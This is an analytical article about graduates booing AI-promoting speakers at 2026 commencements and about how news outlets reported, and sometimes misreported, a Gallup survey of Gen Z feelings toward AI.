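On May 8, Gloria Caulfield, an executive at a property developer, told arts and humanities graduates at the University of Central Florida that the rise of AI was "the next industrial revolution". They booed so loudly that she turned to the people behind her and asked what had happened. Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, report that the crowd then cheered when Caulfield said AI "was not a factor in our lives" a few years ago, and jeered again when she mentioned having it in the palm of one's hand. The cheer is good evidence that the graduates were reacting to AI rather than to Caulfield.

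The next day, Scott Borchetta, the head of Big Machine Records, told graduates at Middle Tennessee State University that AI was "rewriting production as we sit here". When they booed, he replied "Deal with it", and then "Make it work for you", according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). On May 15, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke to about 10,000 graduates at the University of Arizona, and many booed him repeatedly. He told them he understood their fear that "the jobs are evaporating".

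At Marquette University in Milwaukee, students petitioned against having Chris Duffey, an AI specialist at the software company Adobe, as their speaker. The university kept him, and some graduates booed.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was received much better at Carnegie Mellon University on May 10. TechYes' *Commencement x AI, Carnegie Mellon edition* describes "a few ovations" during his nearly 20-minute speech on AI and robotics. A TechCrunch story reposted by AIChief says there was reportedly no audible negative reaction when Huang said AI had "reinvented computing".

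Carnegie Mellon is a leading centre of AI research, and Huang spent that morning looking at students' work in computer science and robotics, according to the university. Many graduates there can expect to benefit from the technology, unlike an aspiring musician in Tennessee. But the speaker and the speech also differed, so this one ceremony cannot show which differences mattered.

### Using the survey to explain the booing

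Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, published on May 17, suggested that Caulfield could have avoided the jeers by checking the polls, since only 18% of young people felt hopeful about AI. The next day, Semafor cited the same figure when discussing the booing. Goldberg's New York Times column, *The generation that grew up with AI hates it*, also mentioned the two together.

Other outlets used the survey's year-on-year changes. CBS News interviewed Hrynowski, who was not surprised by the booing and said, "I felt like I was early to the party." Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *A record number of 18-year-olds are set to graduate into an economy*, presented the changes in excitement, hope and anger alongside a longer decline in young people's wellbeing.

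The share who feel hopeful about AI is a poor guide to who might boo, because the other 82% includes people with no strong feelings about it. Anger is more relevant. If 31% of the graduates at Arizona were angry about AI, there were about 3,100 angry people in the stadium, enough to make a lot of noise. But the 2025 rate of 22% would have meant 2,200, which is also enough, and only 27% were hopeful that year. The survey makes the booing unsurprising, but does not explain why it happened in 2026 rather than a year earlier.

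Gallup had also finished its interviews about nine weeks before Caulfield spoke. It did not ask about protest or technology executives, and it has not published new graduates' feelings separately from those of other young people.

The booing also can't confirm the survey, because the crowds were not a representative sample of Gen Z. A few hundred people can sound like a whole stadium, and some may boo because their neighbours have started. Sami Wargo, a Marquette graduate, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that she had joined students around her in booing. Video of Caulfield's speech spread widely online, so later audiences may have copied earlier ones. Reporters also had little reason to write about the many ceremonies where nobody mentioned AI or nobody objected.

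Some of the booing and shouting had other causes. Schmidt's name appears in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which does not imply wrongdoing, and Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate, said students near her were shouting about the files. According to local reports cited in the TechCrunch story, the booing began before Schmidt came on stage. Lichtenberg's article also covered New York University, where about three dozen students walked out on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Their student government had objected to Haidt's views on diversity programmes and other cultural questions. Lichtenberg acknowledged that this case was less straightforward, and it is hardly evidence about AI.

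The booing at graduation ceremonies shows that some young people feel strongly enough about AI to object in public, which a poll cannot show. A respondent risks nothing by agreeing with "Artificial intelligence makes me angry", but graduates who boo a guest are disrupting their own celebration in front of their families. Nobody had asked them how they felt about AI or given them a list of emotions to choose from.

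Interviews with the graduates also suggest a grievance that Gallup did not ask about. Malone complained that students are "penalized for using" AI, and then had to listen to a speaker who championed it. Wargo had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many of the employers advertised for applicants who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned it. Both women objected to contradictory demands, which people can resent whether or not they dislike AI.

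The booing may also have changed what speakers were willing to say. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, avoided mentioning AI directly in his June speech at Stanford University and told graduates that people had all given him the same advice about the speech. The universities where students had booed were also cautious. Central Florida declined to comment, and a representative of Middle Tennessee State said it was "compassionate about our students' concerns", according to Government Technology.

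### Errors in the coverage

Some of the figures changed as they spread. On April 30, The Verge ran a story headlined "The more young people use AI, the more they hate it", which AIChief reposted and Kotaku summarised. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026), on the news site Futurism, and *3 reasons kids hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), another Fortune article, also used the survey. The table compares some of the claims with Gallup's results.

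| Claim | Where it appeared | What Gallup found |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z workers are over three times as likely as older workers to think AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Lichtenberg, May 18 | 48% of Gen Z workers saw more risk and 15% more benefit |
| The young people who use AI most dislike it most | AIChief, Kotaku | Daily users felt best about it |
| Hope fell by nine percent | Tangermann, CBS News | Hope fell by nine points, or a third |
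| Anxiety is growing | Walsh, The Up and Up | Anxiety was 41%, then 42% |
| 56% of Gen Z use AI | Kotaku | 51% used it weekly and 81% at least occasionally |
| Eight in ten Gen Z students think AI may make learning harder | Lichtenberg, May 20 | 80% of all Gen Z, and 74% of K-12 students, said this of AI built for speed |

The claim about older workers is the most serious of these errors, because it implies a gap between generations that Gallup did not report. Gallup published answers to that question only for employed members of Gen Z. Gallup's wording probably contributed to the error, because its report twice describes Gen Z workers as "more than three times as likely" to think the risks are greater, without finishing the comparison. Gallup's article on the survey completes it with "than to say the reverse", showing that both figures describe Gen Z workers.

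Other mistakes started with Gallup. Lichtenberg wrote on May 20 that fewer than 30% of Gen Z workers trust AI-assisted work. Gallup's report uses almost the same wording, although Gallup had asked which kind of work people would trust *more*. Gizmodo correctly reported that curiosity was the most common feeling, but added that anxiety and anger "closely followed". That phrase also comes from Gallup's report and is wrong about anger, which was 18 points behind curiosity.

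The Verge's headline presents a comparison between generations as if it were one between individuals. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do and are more negative about AI. But within Gen Z, people who dislike AI more tend to use it less, as the story's own interviews illustrate. Sharon Freystaetter, who had left a job in Silicon Valley, told The Verge that almost everyone in her immediate circle was against AI and did not use it.

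Goldberg wrote that the generation most exposed to AI appears to like it least, which fairly describes the difference between age groups. Lichtenberg made the same mistake as The Verge in April, but his May headline got the pattern the right way round, saying that the young people who hate AI are "especially the ones who refuse to even try it".

This error could lead schools and employers to make the wrong decision about lessons and training that require people to use AI. These would probably deepen resentment if using AI made people dislike it, but might help if using it made people like it. Gallup's figures are not enough to determine which is true, but they provide no evidence that using AI makes people dislike it.

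One mistake, confusing percentage points with percent, made the changes look smaller than they were. CBS News reported that the share who felt excited was "14% less than last year", when it had fallen by 14 points, or nearly two-fifths. The share who felt angry rose by 9 points, or about two-fifths.

Leaving out curiosity had the opposite effect. CBS News found students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who represented "all of the emotions mentioned in the Gallup poll", but introduced only one who was hopeful, one who was anxious and one who was close to angry. Tangermann didn't mention curiosity either.

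### What commentators concluded

Lichtenberg drew three different conclusions from the survey in five weeks. In April, he called Gen Z's mood a "verdict" on institutions that had failed them: colleges that discouraged AI, employers that had stopped hiring beginners, and a government with no serious plan for retraining workers. He had evidence for some of these failures. In a separate Gallup survey, more than half of college students said their college discouraged or banned AI, and a Harvard working paper found that junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI. But Gallup did not ask respondents in the Gen Z survey what they thought of colleges, employers or the government, so the "verdict" is Lichtenberg's interpretation.

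On May 18, he argued that the graduates' distress did not begin with AI. Research showed that young workers' mental health had been worsening since the early 2010s, and that Americans' happiness had dropped sharply in 2020 and not fully recovered. Two days later, he wrote that young people disliked AI because it "arrived as a mandate" from adults, and cited the rise in the share of students whose schools had AI rules. That claim is hard to reconcile with his complaint in April that education had turned its back on AI. School rules are also weak evidence of a mandate, since many restrict or forbid AI.

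Stewart and Tanner, writing for Brookings in July, focused more on how to respond. They noted that technology leaders had stopped predicting mass layoffs and begun to describe AI as a help to workers. They thought the new message misdiagnosed the problem, because many young people expect to lose out from AI and better publicity would not change that. They also doubted that voluntary promises, such as paying for the electricity that data centres use, would be enough, and called for binding obligations. Microsoft funds Brookings, as the article disclosed, but an argument for regulating technology companies does not obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

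They take young people's objections seriously, but neither they nor Gallup tested whether regulation would make young people trust AI more. Goldberg's column offers some indirect support, citing Stanford research covering 30 countries in which Americans were the least confident that their leaders could regulate the technology. Goldberg also writes that people elsewhere tend to feel better about AI when the state tries to make sure they benefit. Countries differ in many other ways, so this does not show that new laws would change minds in the United States.

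Some conservatives also sympathised with the young. Abrams (2026) remarked in *The kids are right about AI*, published in the Washington Examiner, that the people who use AI most are also the most opposed to it. This is reasonable as a comparison of age groups, and it counts against dismissing the critics as people who have never tried the technology. But people can be familiar with a chatbot without knowing how AI will affect the job market in ten years.

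Several writers presented the survey as part of a wider backlash against AI. Goldberg listed the 18% figure alongside calls from left-wing and right-wing politicians to halt new data centres, a television comedy that attacks AI, and a firebomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' article on the "hate wave" reported that a record number of data centre projects were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. These events are evidence of opposition to AI, but the people involved may have little in common. A homeowner worried about electricity bills and a student worried about finding work could both be angry at AI companies but want different things from them.

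Tangermann and Lichtenberg also cited a claim that 44% of Gen Z workers were sabotaging their employers' AI plans. The claim comes from a survey by a research firm and Writer, a company that sells AI. According to Tangermann, the survey's examples of sabotage ranged from refusing to use AI tools to entering confidential company information into chatbots. An employee who likes AI might well share confidential information this way out of carelessness, so the figure is poor evidence of a revolt.

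### Replies from the industry and others

Axios reported that AI executives at several leading companies had been surprised by how negative public opinion was. They considered AI as inevitable as the internet. Rahul Vohra, who runs the email company Superhuman Mail, said of the poor polling, "We don't really see that." That may be true of his own customers, but people who choose an email assistant with AI are unlikely to object to it.

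Others thought that resistance was pointless. FOX 10 Phoenix's *CEO defends AI after graduates boo commencement speech* reported that Borchetta warned students that rapid technological change was unavoidable. At the Cannes Film Festival, the actress Demi Moore called fighting AI "a battle that we will lose" and said that finding ways to work with it was more valuable, The American Conservative reported.

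Even if they are right that AI will stay, that does not answer the graduates' complaints, because someone can accept that employers will use AI and still object to how they use it. Avriel Epps, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, told Axios that the technology is here to stay but need not replace people or become part of every aspect of their lives. Telling young people that they have no choice may make them angrier. Julie Lee, a psychologist who studies Gen Z, told CBS News that many of her young patients feel others are pushing AI on them with a "just deal with it" attitude, which is close to what Borchetta told his audience.

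Gallup's data provide a better argument that the coverage overstated the backlash. Fewer than a third of young people said that AI made them angry, about half were curious about it, and about half used it every week. A headline saying that a generation "hates" AI goes well beyond these results. But they don't show that the executives can ignore the change, since anger rose and excitement fell while young people kept using the products.

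### Later in 2026

Coverage continued after the graduation season. In August, Axios said its own youth poll showed "suspicion, mistrust and fatalism" about AI, though only 3% of respondents said they had lost a job to it. The same month, Park reported that Pew had also found growing concern among young adults, which gave journalists a second source for a trend that many had reported from Gallup's survey alone.

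In August, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation also published their annual survey of Gen Z, and its results were less gloomy than the graduation stories. Gallup found that young people remained generally optimistic about the future, although many were less confident that they were prepared for it. That survey asked about life in general, so both descriptions can be accurate.

By September, Gallup was using the word "paradox" for rich Western countries as well as for young Americans. Gault covered Gallup's global study under the headline "Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway". The headline equated frequent use with love, the reverse of The Verge's confusion between using AI and liking it.
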